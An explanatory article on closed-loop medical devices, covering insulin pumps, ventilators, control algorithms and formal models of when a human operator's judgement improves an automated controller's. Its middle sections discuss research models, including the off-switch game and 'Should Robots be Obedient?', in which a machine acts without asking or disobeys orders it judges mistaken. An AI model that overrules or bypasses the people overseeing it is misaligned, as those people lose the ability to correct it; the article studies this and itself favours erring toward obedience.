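# Human or Automated Control in Medical Devices: When the Operator Adds Value and When the Controller Knows Better

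## How a closed-loop medical device works and where a person fits in

A closed-loop medical device measures something in a patient's body and automatically adjusts the treatment to keep that measurement near a chosen value. The best-known example is the automated insulin pump, which people with type 1 diabetes wear because their bodies make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Hospitals have similar devices for breathing support, anaesthesia, blood pressure and body temperature. With almost all of these devices, a patient or clinician still has to set up the device, give it information, watch it and sometimes override its settings. It is hard to know when that person's judgement improves the treatment and when it makes it worse.

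The person wearing a closed-loop device may want a different dose from the one it calculates. In *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use*, Lawton, Blackburn and colleagues (2019) interviewed 24 adults, teenagers and parents before and after three months with an insulin pump whose rate a computer program reset every ten minutes. One adult gave extra insulin by hand because the program did not seem to be bringing high glucose down fast enough, and later decided that these corrections had kept it from working out the right dose. Another added insulin by hand after seeing glucose climb and remembering an uncounted cream cake or biscuit. This second wearer knew about food that no sensor on the device could detect, whereas the first had only a different opinion about how quickly glucose ought to fall. Both judgments are the wearers' own, and they could not be checked by repeating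 the same day without the extra insulin.

### The parts of the loop

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls these machines physiologic closed-loop controlled devices. Its 2023 guidance for manufacturers, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, defines such a device as one that "automatically adjusts or maintains a physiologic variable(s)" by delivering or removing energy or a substance, using feedback from a sensor on the patient. This excludes a pump that releases the same dose every night, because it doesn't respond to the body's state, and a bedside monitor that sounds an alarm, because it measures without treating.

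A sensor takes the measurement, a controller (the algorithm) turns it into a treatment setting, and an actuator, such as a pump or a gas blender, carries out the setting. The patient's body closes the loop because the treatment changes the variable that the sensor measures next. The controller also needs a target, which is the value or range at which it should hold the variable. The error is the gap between the measurement and the target. A disturbance is anything besides the treatment that changes the variable, such as a meal, another drug or a change of position in bed.

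The Omnipod 5, a disposable insulin pump that sticks to the skin, is an example of a closed-loop device. According to *Closed-loop therapy* (Royston, Hovorka and Boughton, 2025), the controller receives a glucose reading every five minutes, predicts glucose over the next 60 minutes, and compares the prediction with the target. The pump then delivers a very small dose of insulin if one is needed. This cycle repeats 288 times a day.

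Controllers differ in how they get from error to dose. One common design, proportional-integral-derivative control, adds up the present error, the error that has accumulated over time and the speed at which the error is changing. With $e(t)$ as measured glucose minus the target, the dose rate is

$$u(t) = k_p\left(e(t) + \frac{1}{T_i}\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + T_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}\right)$$

where $k_p$, $T_i$ and $T_d$ are constants that somebody has to choose. The other common design, model predictive control, contains a mathematical model of the patient. As Khodaei, Candelino and colleagues (2019), in *Physiological Closed-Loop Control (PCLC) Systems*, explain, it searches for the series of doses with the best predicted result over a planning window, gives only the first dose of the series, then measures again and plans afresh. The Omnipod 5 uses the predictive design and a rival pump,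 the Medtronic 780G, a version of the proportional one.

A ventilator can run two loops at once. *Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV™) in ICU patients* describes one example, IntelliVent-ASV, an automated mode on Hamilton Medical ventilators. The physician sets one target for the oxygen saturation of the blood, which a light sensor on the skin estimates, and another for the carbon dioxide at the end of each exhaled breath. If the exhaled carbon dioxide is too high, the ventilation controller raises the pressure or rate of the next breaths so that the lungs clear more of the gas. Meanwhile, the oxygenation controller compares the saturation with its target and changes the share of oxygen in the air, or the pressure that stays in the lungs between breaths and keeps them from collapsing. Arnal, Garnero and colleagues (2012), in *Use of a fully closed-loop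 ventilation mode in long-term ventilated ICU patients*, note that the machine uses exhaled carbon dioxide as its input when the patient makes no effort to breathe, and breathing rate when the patient does.

Two physical limits constrain what a controller can do. First, its sensor often measures only a proxy for the quantity being controlled. The FDA points out that continuous blood sampling may be impossible in newborns, so a device meant to control the oxygen saturation of arterial blood has to rely on a skin sensor's estimate. Second, its actuator may work in only one direction. A ventilator can lower the oxygen again on the next breath, but an insulin pump can only stop delivering insulin. One person interviewed by Lawton and colleagues recognized before ever wearing the device that "it can't suck the insulin back out".

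### Four things an operator can do

The operator can choose the target. CamAPS FX, a phone app that runs an insulin pump, has a default target of 104 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL), which the user can set anywhere between 80 and 200. On the ventilator, the physician selects the patient's condition (normal lungs, acute respiratory distress syndrome, chronically high carbon dioxide or brain injury), and the machine loads default ranges that staff can change.

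The operator can tune the controller's parameters, the numbers that describe the patient's body or set how strongly the controller reacts. Insulin systems differ in how much of this tuning they leave to a person. Tandem's Control-IQ relies on background insulin rates and sensitivity factors (how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose) that a person programs in advance, and it does not learn. CamAPS FX estimates the sensitivity itself, starting from body weight and total daily insulin, and keeps revising it.

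Third, the user can announce events to the controller. Users of most insulin systems enter the amount of carbohydrate in a meal, while iLet users only choose one of three meal sizes. The wearers in the interviews wanted to announce more than their system would accept. One asked for a button for a lazy day and a way to distinguish hard exercise from a walk. Because the pump can add insulin but not remove it, a wrong announcement can do harm that the controller cannot repair. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* warns that the loop cannot make up for too large a mealtime dose after the user has overestimated the carbohydrate.

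Finally, the operator can override the output by giving a dose manually or switching the automation off. The controller may still adjust its later output in response. The wearer who had eaten the cake expected the program to count the extra insulin and deliver less later, so the manual dose would only speed up a correction that was coming anyway. If the controller learns, an override also changes the data it learns from.

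### Manual, hybrid and fully automatic

In manual treatment a person makes every change. A hybrid closed loop, in the insulin field, adjusts delivery by itself between meals but still relies on the user to announce them. A fully closed loop works without required announcements. People in the field dispute that last term: Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026), in *Fully closed-loop systems*, report that some apply it to any system that does without meal announcements, some only to a system that needs no input at all, and some only where no human even oversees it. When they wrote, in January 2026, no manufacturer had clearance to sell a system for use without meal announcements, though some people with diabetes were already doing without them on open-source software. In October, Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, could still describe automated insulin delivery as dependent on meal and exercise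 announcements. (How much the announcements contribute is a matter for experiments that take them away.)

A single device can control some settings automatically and leave others to a person. If the physician enters into the *IntelliVent* ventilator that the patient has a brain injury, the machine keeps adjusting the oxygen, but the physician must set the pressure between breaths by hand.

How much a person must tell the device is separate from whether the person must act before treatment changes. Marks, van Rheede and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation*, a tutorial on devices that stimulate nerves electrically, distinguish a human "in the loop", who makes every change to the therapy, from a human "on the loop", who sets the starting point and the limits and then monitors. Software that calculates a dose but waits for a nurse's approval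 keeps the human in the loop. If the person is busy or asleep, a device that needs approval keeps the old setting and one that doesn't applies the new setting, and either setting could be bad for the patient. Marks and colleagues hold that automation lets the clinical team step in less often but leaves it just as responsible. They may be too optimistic about how attentive people stay, and the FDA asks manufacturers to plan for users who trust the device too much and for the handover when automation stops.

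### Three questions about the patient

In this setting, domain knowledge means knowing what the treatment should aim for, how this patient's body responds to it, and what is happening to the patient now.

They match the operator's first three powers fairly closely. Choosing a target sets the aim, tuning parameters describes the body's response, and an announcement reports a present event. An override can be based on any of the three, and it is impossible to tell which from a log entry that reads only "extra dose, 2 p.m." The wearer who had eaten the cake was correcting the controller's information about the present, while the impatient wearer was disputing its estimate of the body's response.

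A feedback controller cannot determine what its target should be from its measurements alone. Glucose readings show the current glucose level, but not whether 104 is a better target than 130. Even a default target is a human decision that the designers made without knowing the patient. The FDA recognizes that a device might set its own target and asks manufacturers to declare this, but the device would still need a further goal to guide that choice.

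Clinicians often have more information than the device about the patient's present state. The FDA asks manufacturers to identify where accepted care relies on a comprehensive assessment of the patient but the device will use a single measured variable. In *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, a trial protocol, staff start the ventilator's automated mode within about ten minutes of the patient's arrival in intensive care, once the first blood sample is back. If carbon dioxide in the arterial blood differs from carbon dioxide in the breath by 5 millimetres of mercury or more, they adjust the target for the breath, because the ventilator would otherwise hold the blood level at the wrong value. They make the correction through the target because the ventilator has no other way to take in the blood result.

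A controller may well be better than a person at predicting how a patient's body will respond to a dose. That response varies between patients, and in the same patient over the day and the course of an illness, and a learning controller has a record of doses and effects too large for anyone to keep in mind. A parent told Lawton and colleagues that they had stepped in whenever their son's glucose fell, and that control became "a lot better" once they stopped. In *Interviews with Indigenous Māori with type 1 diabetes using open-source automated insulin delivery*, people who had overridden their systems when in doubt made similar admissions. These accounts are suggestive at best, since a system that learns over several days would probably have improved during the same days whatever the parent did. What a controller has learned also goes out of date. Another parent found that the controller,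 which drew on about three days of data, took a long time to readjust when the school holidays changed the child's routine.

### What a fair comparison requires

A comparison between a person and a controller is flawed by design unless both face the same decision. A single parent in the interviews explained that work left no time to attend to diabetes every minute, but that the device could. If a controller does better than that parent over three months, the reason may be constant attention rather than better judgement. A test of judgement would have both choose a setting for the same patient at the same moment, each with the information they would have in practice.

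A fair comparison of the wearer and the controller also requires that they have the same goal. A wearer might let glucose rise to 150 mg/dL before a bicycle ride to avoid collapsing on the road, while the controller tries to hold it at 110. Scoring both by their distance from 110 would count the wearer's caution as an error.

The usual outcome measure for insulin systems is time in range, the share of time that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. It is a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for what matters to the patient, in this case avoiding dangerous lows now and damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves later. Researchers have not settled on which surrogate to use. According to Isaacs, Breakthrough T1D, a diabetes research charity, grades fully closed loops in its 2026 roadmap by time in a tighter range, 70 to 140 mg/dL, because emerging evidence links that measure more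 closely to damage in small blood vessels. The lowest main grade requires more than 50% of the time in the tighter range, roughly equivalent to 70% in the usual range, and the highest requires more than 90% in the tighter range. Glucose must also stay below 54 mg/dL for less than 1% of the time, and users' own reports of distress and quality of life count equally.

Surrogates of this kind somewhat favour the controller, since they summarise the one measured number it is designed to keep near its target. They can also hide a patient's deterioration. The FDA describes how a device may hold a variable steady by giving more and more treatment while the patient gets worse, so the alarm that would have alerted a nurse never sounds. On a ventilator, the oxygen saturation would look excellent throughout, and the rising oxygen setting would be the only sign that the lungs were failing.

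## When a second judge improves a decision: the formal arguments

An operator can improve a controller's dosing even when a fair comparison shows that the controller's doses are, on average, closer to the right dose. The operator may have information that the controller lacks, and using both judgments can then give better doses than using either alone. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly when this happens.

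### Two estimates of one dose

Take a mealtime dose of insulin. The controller calculates one figure, the wearer has another in mind, and each misses the right dose by an amount that varies from meal to meal. Let $s_c$ be the typical size (the standard deviation) of the controller's errors and $s_h$ that of the operator's. Let $r$ be the correlation between them, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and close to 1 if both figures tend to be too high at the same meals. Assume that neither figure is too high or too low on average. If the final dose gives weight $w$ to the operator's figure and $1-w$ to the controller's, the variance of its error is

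$$V(w) = (1-w)^2 s_c^2 + w^2 s_h^2 + 2w(1-w)\,r\,s_c s_h$$

The best weight is the one at which the slope of this curve is zero:

$$-2(1-w)s_c^2 + 2w s_h^2 + 2(1-2w)\,r\,s_c s_h = 0$$

$$w^* = \frac{s_c^2 - r\,s_c s_h}{s_c^2 + s_h^2 - 2r\,s_c s_h}$$

In *The forecast combination puzzle*, Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues trace this result to Bates and Granger, who published it in 1969 for pairs of economic forecasts. When two judgments are combined with the best weight, the error variance is never larger than that of the better judge alone. *Combination of Forecasts*, a set of teaching notes, calls this theorem "Diversification Pays".

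Suppose the controller's typical error is 1 unit of insulin and the operator's is 2 units. If the errors are uncorrelated, the best weight on the operator is 1/5, which cuts the error variance by a fifth, from 1 to 0.8, even though the operator's errors are twice as large. But if the correlation is 0.5, the numerator of the weight is 1 − 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 0, so the operator adds nothing.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the operator | Error variance at that weight | Error variance if they split the difference |
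|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.80 | 2.05 |

The negative weight at a correlation of 0.8 is correct, though it looks like a mistake. At that correlation, the operator's error is mostly a larger version of the controller's. When the operator's figure is higher than the controller's, both are therefore probably too high, and the best dose is below the controller's figure. Few clinicians would accept a device that gave less when asked for more, so in practice a less accurate person helps only when the correlation is below $s_c/s_h$, the ratio of the smaller error to the larger.

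The last column shows that, in every row, splitting the difference between the operator and the controller gives a worse dose than ignoring the operator. With unrelated errors, giving the operator any weight above 0.4 is worse than ignoring the operator, and a full override (a weight of 1) quadruples the error variance.

A person and a controller make similar errors mostly because they rely on the same evidence. If the glucose sensor reads 20 mg/dL too high, the pump will calculate too large an insulin dose, and so will a wearer who relies on its screen. Their errors differ more when the person has another source of evidence, such as a finger-prick test, a laboratory result or the memory of a recent meal. A rough guess based on different evidence may therefore improve a decision more than a careful second opinion based on the same screen.

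Researchers have measured correlations between people and machines on other tasks. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had people and image-recognition programs label 4,800 pictures, many of them hard to make out because of added noise. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a program, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs. At a correlation of 0.4, the formula gives a second judge some weight until their typical error is 2.5 times that of the first. At 0.7, the limit is about 1.4 times. Labelling pictures is very different from dosing insulin, so these numbers are a rough guide at best, but they suggest why a person may be a better partner for a controller than a second controller would be.

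Nobody knows the best weight in advance, so someone has to estimate it from past cases. Claeskens and colleagues show how much error this estimate adds. If the error in the weight is unrelated to the errors in the doses, the added error variance is the variance of the estimated weight multiplied by the variance of the gap between the two doses. In the example with unrelated errors, the gap has a variance of 5, so an estimated weight that is typically off by 0.2 adds 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 to the error variance, which cancels the entire gain. A manufacturer with records from thousands of users could estimate an average weight quite precisely, but the right weight for one new patient would have to be estimated from a few days of data.

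### When the override is all or nothing

Few devices set a value by averaging the operator's judgment with the controller's, with a weight of, say, one fifth on the operator's. An override replaces the controller's setting completely, so its value depends on when the operator uses it.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Out of 1,000 decisions, let 50 (5%) involve something the controller cannot see, such as an unannounced meal. The operator catches 60% of them, and each catch is worth 10 points of benefit to the patient, which makes 30 catches and 300 points. In the other 950 decisions the controller is right and an override costs 2 points. The operator can afford 150 needless overrides before the 300 points are gone, which is about 16% of ordinary decisions. More generally, if $p$ is the share of decisions with an unseen event, $q$ the share of these that the operator catches, $G$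 the gain from a catch and $C$ the cost of a needless override, overriding pays as long as the rate of needless overrides stays below

$$\frac{p\,q\,G}{(1-p)\,C}$$

At that limit, only 30 of the 180 overrides are justified. An auditor who read the log would find five mistakes for every good call and might well conclude that the operator should stop overriding, even though the good from the 30 justified overrides exactly offsets the harm from the other 150. Counting how often overrides are right is a poor way to judge them unless the auditor also knows how much good or harm each kind does.

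If better sensing cuts unseen events from 5% of decisions to 1%, the operator catches 6 of the 10 that remain in every 1,000 decisions, which gains 60 points. Just 30 needless overrides in the 990 ordinary decisions, or about 3%, would cancel that gain. An operator who overrides needlessly 10% of the time used to bring a net gain of 110 points per 1,000 decisions and now brings a net loss of 138, because the device leaves fewer errors to correct while the operator's judgement stays the same.

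That conclusion depends on the remaining events being no more serious than the ones the sensor now handles, which is doubtful. Designers tend to fix common problems first, and those that remain may be rare and dangerous. If each remaining catch were worth 50 points, the limit would return to about 15%. The harm from a needless override matters as much. If a needless dose of insulin, which the pump cannot take back, subtracts 5 points instead of 2, the original limit drops from 16% to about 6%.

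An announcement avoids part of this trade-off. When the wearer enters the forgotten cake, the controller can use that information to calculate the dose without the wearer's larger dosing error.

### When each sees only part of the situation

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, asked who should make the final decision when a person and a machine want the same outcome but have different observations. In their game, the machine can act at once, wait for the person's approval or switch itself off. If the person has all the relevant information the machine has, there is a best strategy in which the machine always waits. In the reverse case, there is one in which it never waits. Both results hold even if neither party sees everything.

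The harder case, and the usual one in a hospital, is when the person and the machine each have part of the information. In an example from Garber and colleagues, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the machine knows which system the deletion program is written for. A matching program earns 3 points on the old system and 5 on the new. An old program on the new system fails harmlessly (−1), while a new program on the old system crashes the computer (−5). If the machine always asks before running the program, the pair can average at most 1 point. If it runs old programs immediately and asks only about new ones, the average rises to 1.75. Always asking does worse because the person answers using only their own information, so the machine's information goes unused.

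A medical device that needs approval for every change has the same weakness, and one that never requests it has the opposite weakness. The result assumes that asking imposes no burden and that the person answers rationally, which is unlikely to hold for a night nurse with six patients.

The person who receives a question must also know what it implies. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot whose sensors detect a broken shelf bracket that its supervisor cannot see. The average payoff is 430 for a safe retrieval and −840 for a hazardous one. The supervisor, who puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Since asking lowers the payoff by 100 and would change nothing, the robot goes ahead without asking, and the load falls. If both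 sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the supervisor will stop it when it asks. By the same logic, a device that calls for help too often in harmless cases loses the benefit of the nurse's judgement in serious ones.

### A machine that learns the goal from imperfect orders

In the arguments so far, both parties agree on what a good result is. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, drop that assumption and study a machine that has to infer the goal from the orders it receives. At every step a human gives an order, and a robot (their word for any autonomous system) observes the situation and the order and then either obeys or does something else. The value of an action $a$ in situation $s$ is a weighted sum of its features:

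$$R(s,a) = \theta^{\top}\phi(s,a)$$

For an insulin pump, the features $\phi$ might be the expected hours of high glucose, the risk of a dangerous low and the number of alarms at night, and the weights $\theta$ would describe how much this patient minds each of them. Only the human knows $\theta$, but the human also makes mistakes. The probability of an order is proportional to $\exp(R/\beta)$, so the human nearly always orders the best action when $\beta$ is small and orders almost at random when $\beta$ is large.

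Milli and colleagues define the autonomy advantage as the extra value the robot expects to achieve over simply following the order:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,\text{robot's action}) - R(s,\text{human's order})\right]$$

Whenever the robot obeys, the difference is zero, so it can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying. The best possible robot picks the action that does best on average across the values of $\theta$ that the orders so far leave plausible. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot's advantage is never negative, and that always obeying is the best policy only if the human is perfectly rational.

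This is because the human's orders are evidence about the goal. If the human never makes mistakes, the latest order is best under every value of $\theta$ that fits the orders, so the robot cannot find a better action. If the human does make mistakes, they vary from one order to the next while the goal stays the same, so a long record of orders gives a better estimate of the goal than any single order does. In the long run, the robot obeys only when the order is right. It can improve more on the orders of an erratic human than on those of a careful one, but this takes longer because erratic orders are weaker evidence.

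All this assumes that the robot's list of features is complete. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues found that robots with irrelevant extra features still gained an advantage and were, if anything, too obedient. Robots that lacked a feature the human cared about disobeyed too often, and some did worse than if they had simply followed orders. A pump could fail in this way with the wearer who lets glucose rise before a bicycle ride. If the pump's model includes only distance from the target, no value of $\theta$ makes the order sensible, so the program treats it as a slip and corrects it.

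Milli and colleagues propose that the robot obey for a trial period, ten orders in the simulation, and check for each order separately whether it could have reproduced that order from the order alone. A robot with a complete list of features nearly always can, because almost any single sensible order is the best choice under some goal. Frequent failures suggest that a feature is missing, and the robot should then keep obeying. In the simulations, this check helped the robots that lacked features and did not make the others perform worse. Milli and colleagues advise building machines that "err on the side of obedience" until the machines' models of people are better, which seems right for medicine too.

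The model's central assumption, that the human knows the goal, is reasonable for a medical device when the goal is the patient's own preference. An adult with diabetes can decide how much risk of low glucose at night is worth accepting for better glucose by day, and no one else can know this. The assumption is weaker when the goal depends on a medical fact. A physician who sets an oxygen target believes that patients survive more often at that level, and the belief may be wrong. If it is, a machine that learns from a thousand consistent orders will learn the error too, because averaging removes occasional slips but not a mistake the physician makes every time.

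The model also leaves out the kind of knowledge that operators of these devices most often have. Milli's robot observes the whole situation and lacks only the human's information about the goal. A closed-loop device often has the goal, because someone has entered the target, but lacks information about the situation, such as a recent meal or blood result. The theorem therefore does not support letting a pump overrule a wearer who has just eaten.

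*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) relaxes the central assumption by letting the person learn what is good for them along the way. In each round the person asks for one of several options, the robot supplies that option or a different one, and only the person sees how well it worked. If the person always asks for whatever has worked best so far and the robot supplies the most frequent request, the pair can settle permanently on an inferior option. A robot that accounts for the person's learning does better, partly by trying options the person would not have tried. This model roughly fits a new pump wearer who experiments with settings and sees the result by the evening. It does not fit a physician who chooses an oxygen target, because the physician sees one survival or death per patient, perhaps weeks later, and cannot tell how much the target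 contributed.

### Overlap and double counting

A person who receives good information can still use it badly. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) use a single model to account for both the value of information and its misuse when a machine advises and a person decides. They define a signal's value of information as the reduction in expected loss from using the signal in the best possible way. For a person with an adviser, the relevant measure is marginal value, or how much the machine's signal adds to the information the person already has.

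A machine's marginal value can be far larger than its value on its own. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A physician and a machine, using different evidence, each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm in 1% of healthy people. The chance of disease is only 6.5% after one positive verdict, which may be too low to justify treatment, but 83.1% after two, which can be enough to decide. By contrast, a very accurate machine may add almost nothing if it reads the same X-ray as an expert and relies on the same features.

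For squared error and several other common measures of loss, the benefit of advice equals its marginal value minus a penalty for misuse. If the penalty exceeds the marginal value, the advice makes the person's decisions worse. Amin and colleagues analyse a kind of misuse called correlation neglect, which means treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they partly rest on the same facts. For example, a physician sees a low oxygen reading and suspects a failing lung. A program that has used the same reading then reports a high risk, and the physician counts the reading twice by taking the report as separate confirmation.

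To measure the shared part, the model treats all evidence as a pool of equally informative cues. The person has some of them, the machine has some, and the overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the machine's cues that the person already has. Let $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ be the precision (one divided by the error variance) of the person's evidence and the machine's, and $\tau_0$ the precision of what everyone knows before looking at the patient. Under squared error the expected losses are:

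$$L_{\text{person}} = \frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_H}, \qquad L_{\text{machine}} = \frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_A}, \qquad L_{\text{assisted}} = \frac{1}{T} + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}$$

with $T = \tau_0 + \tau_H + \tau_A$. The last term is the price of overlap. Comparing the three losses shows who should decide. The table does this for $\tau_0 = \tau_H = 1$, so that a machine precision of 1 means that the machine has as much evidence as the person.

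| Overlap | Person alone does best | Assisted person does best | Machine alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | never | machine precision below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 0.85 | below 1 | never | above 1 |

When the person already has less than half of the machine's evidence, even a weak machine helps. Above one half, a weak machine does harm, because counting the shared evidence twice outweighs the little new evidence it adds. Above a higher limit, 0.75 for these values, the assisted person is never the best of the three. A device's accuracy when tested alone therefore does not show whether giving its output to a clinician will help.

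### Whether the machine alone must win in the end

In every row of the table, the machine alone does best once its evidence is good enough. Amin and colleagues conclude that "automation is inevitable" as machines improve. The algebra is correct, but the conclusion rests on assumptions that a medical device may not meet.

One assumption is that people never get better at using the advice. Amin and colleagues point out that an assisted person who allows correctly for the overlap is never worse than the machine alone. A follow-up by the same team, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), describes inevitable automation as a sign of human misuse, not a consequence of the information itself. The team also checked the assumed misuse against data on online workers who answered exam questions with help from one of two older language models.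 The data ruled out complete correlation neglect. The bigger fault was too little trust, since the workers gave the advice only about 28% of the weight it deserved.

In the version of the model that Kong and colleagues use, with complete correlation neglect, a weak machine harms someone this sceptical only if the overlap exceeds about 86%, compared with 50% for someone who gives the advice full weight. But the sceptic also makes too little use of a good machine. Even with no overlap, the machine alone does better than the sceptic using its advice once it has about 2.3 times as much evidence as the person, whereas it never does better than someone who trusts it fully.

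The conclusion also requires the machine's evidence to keep growing, but the model limits that growth. Amin and colleagues divide the cues into those the machine can reach, such as test results, and those it cannot, such as some bedside observations. A better algorithm gets more out of the reachable cues but can't go beyond them. Suppose a nurse has ten cues and the ventilator can reach twelve, a third of which overlap with the nurse's. If ten cues have a precision of 1, and general knowledge does too, the machine alone would do best only with more than twenty cues, which is more than it can reach. With all twelve, the expected loss is 0.50 for the nurse alone, 0.45 for the machine alone and 0.39 for the nurse with the machine's advice, including the effect of double counting.

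Adding sensors to the ventilator for the nurse's other six cues reverses the result. The ventilator now has all of the nurse's information and more, so its loss falls to 0.36, while the loss of a nurse who double-counts its advice rises to 0.40. The nurse no longer improves the decision because the ventilator has access to the bedside observations. With a better algorithm but no new sensors, the nurse would still have contributed. The same effect cut the tolerable rate of needless overrides from 16% to 3%.

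The model also covers only three arrangements, and closed-loop devices often use a fourth, in which the person supplies information and the controller decides. In the example before the new sensors, a controller that received the nurse's six private cues and counted every cue once would have a loss of 0.36, lower than any of the other three. Any misuse of the cues would then be a fault in the program, which engineers can look for. For instance, if a meal entry arrives after glucose has begun to rise, a controller could count the same carbohydrate twice unless its designers had allowed for late entries. So a controller that should make the final decision may still need information from a person.

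Nobody can list a nurse's cues in practice, but it is possible to estimate their value. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, propose taking past cases with known outcomes and predicting each outcome twice, once from the machine's decisions alone and once from the machine's and the person's together. The gain in the best achievable result is the value the person's decisions add. Statistical tests for human expertise in treatment records rest on a similar comparison. The method detects only knowledge that affects people's decisions. If a nurse notices that a patient looks worse but leaves the settings alone because the ventilator seems to be coping, the estimate won't include that knowledge.

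## Delay, advance notice and faulty sensors: what control engineering predicts

The value of what a person tells a device also depends on when they tell it. An insulin pump that is told about a meal in advance can start dosing immediately. Otherwise it has to wait until the sensor shows glucose rising, and the insulin then takes more time to work. Control engineers distinguish feedback, acting on an error after measuring it, from feedforward, acting on a known disturbance before it causes an error. Bequette, Cameron and colleagues (2016) count the ordinary mealtime dose of insulin as feedforward in *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas*.

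Feedback responds to the error itself, so the controller gives more insulin when glucose is high, whether the cause is bread, an infection or a stressful day. Feedforward responds only to an event that somebody has announced, and if the announcement is wrong, feedback has to correct the resulting error later.

### How a controller arrives at a dose

*Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* (Sriram, Abar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Duke University, describes a computer simulation in which a proportional-integral-derivative controller holds blood pressure near a target. The controller adds three terms: the present error multiplied by 0.3, the accumulated error multiplied by 0.014 and the error's rate of change multiplied by 0.01. If the pressure stays 20 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) too low, the first term contributes 0.3 × 20 = 6 units of drug effect. The second starts at zero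 and grows by 0.28 every second, so it matches the first after about 21 seconds. A patient who responds weakly to the drug therefore gets more of it, without anyone having to enter the weak response into the controller. The third term reduces the dose when the pressure is already recovering fast, but with a multiplier of 0.01 it hardly matters here.

The accumulated error can cause problems when treatment acts slowly. Glucose stays high for a long time after a meal whatever the pump does, so the second term keeps growing, and the pump may still be adding insulin when the earlier doses take effect. Engineers call this windup, and *In silico design and validation of a time-varying PID controller* describes it as a possible cause of low glucose after meals.

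A model predictive controller can avoid this because it tracks the insulin that has yet to act. Suppose glucose is 90 mg/dL above target, one unit lowers it by 40, and 1.5 units from earlier doses have yet to act. Those will lower glucose by 60, so the controller gives 0.75 units to cover the remaining 30. A controller that used only the present error would give 2.25 units.

Prediction is a good way to compensate for slow insulin, but a controller can't forecast a breakfast that nobody has announced. *The CRUMB study*, a small randomized trial in adolescents, found that a proportional-integral-derivative system reacted more strongly to unannounced breakfasts than a predictive system did. The two performed about equally well when the wearers announced their breakfasts.

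### What fifteen minutes' notice is worth

Suppose that after a meal, glucose rises by 2 mg/dL per minute and insulin takes 40 minutes to act. Even if the pump gives the right dose the moment the rise begins, glucose will climb by 2 × 40 = 80 mg/dL before the insulin can stop it. If the wearer announces the meal 15 minutes before the rise begins and the pump doses at once, the insulin acts 25 minutes into the rise, and glucose climbs by 50 mg/dL.

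The sensor adds a delay of its own. According to Bequette and colleagues, its signal trails blood glucose by 5 to 10 minutes, and filtering and similar steps usually add another 5 to 10. An announcement bypasses all of this. With a rise of $r$ per minute, an insulin delay of $d$, a sensor delay of $s$ and notice of $n$ minutes (up to $d$), the smallest possible climb is

$$r(d+s)\ \text{with feedback alone}, \qquad r(d-n)\ \text{with an announcement}$$

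The table uses a sensor delay of 15 minutes.

| Rise per minute (mg/dL) | Insulin delay | Climb with feedback alone | Climb if announced as the rise begins | Climb if announced 15 minutes earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 minutes | 110 | 80 | 50 |
| 2 | 20 minutes | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 40 minutes | 33 | 24 | 15 |

Real insulin takes effect gradually. Aspart, a common rapid-acting type, appears in the blood after about 9 minutes, according to *Expert Group Recommendations on the Effective Use of Bolus Insulin*, and Bequette and colleagues put the peak effect of such insulins at around 75 minutes. Forty minutes is a fair single figure for the delay.

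The rate of 2 mg/dL a minute is harder to support. In *Comparative pharmacodynamic and pharmacokinetic characteristics of subcutaneous insulin glulisine and insulin aspart*, glucose rose by an average of 33 to 40 mg/dL and peaked about an hour after a standard meal, a rate of roughly 0.6 mg/dL a minute. But these people had type 2 diabetes, so most probably still made some insulin, and they had also injected some before eating. Someone with type 1 diabetes and no mealtime dose would see a faster rise. A 2008 hospital study cited in *Current treatment options and challenges in patients with Type 1 diabetes* found that peaks with and without a dose 15 minutes before the meal differed by 32 mg/dL, which is between the table's values of 18 for a slow rise and 60 for a fast one.

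Faster insulin would make meal announcements less necessary. A newer form of aspart reaches the blood in about 5 minutes, and *Low-Order Nonlinear Animal Model of Glucose Dynamics* (2020) argues that delivering insulin into the abdomen would shorten the delay considerably. In the table, halving the insulin delay leaves the benefit of early notice unchanged at 60 mg/dL. However, a person who starts a meal at 110 mg/dL without announcing it would then peak at 180, just inside the usual range.

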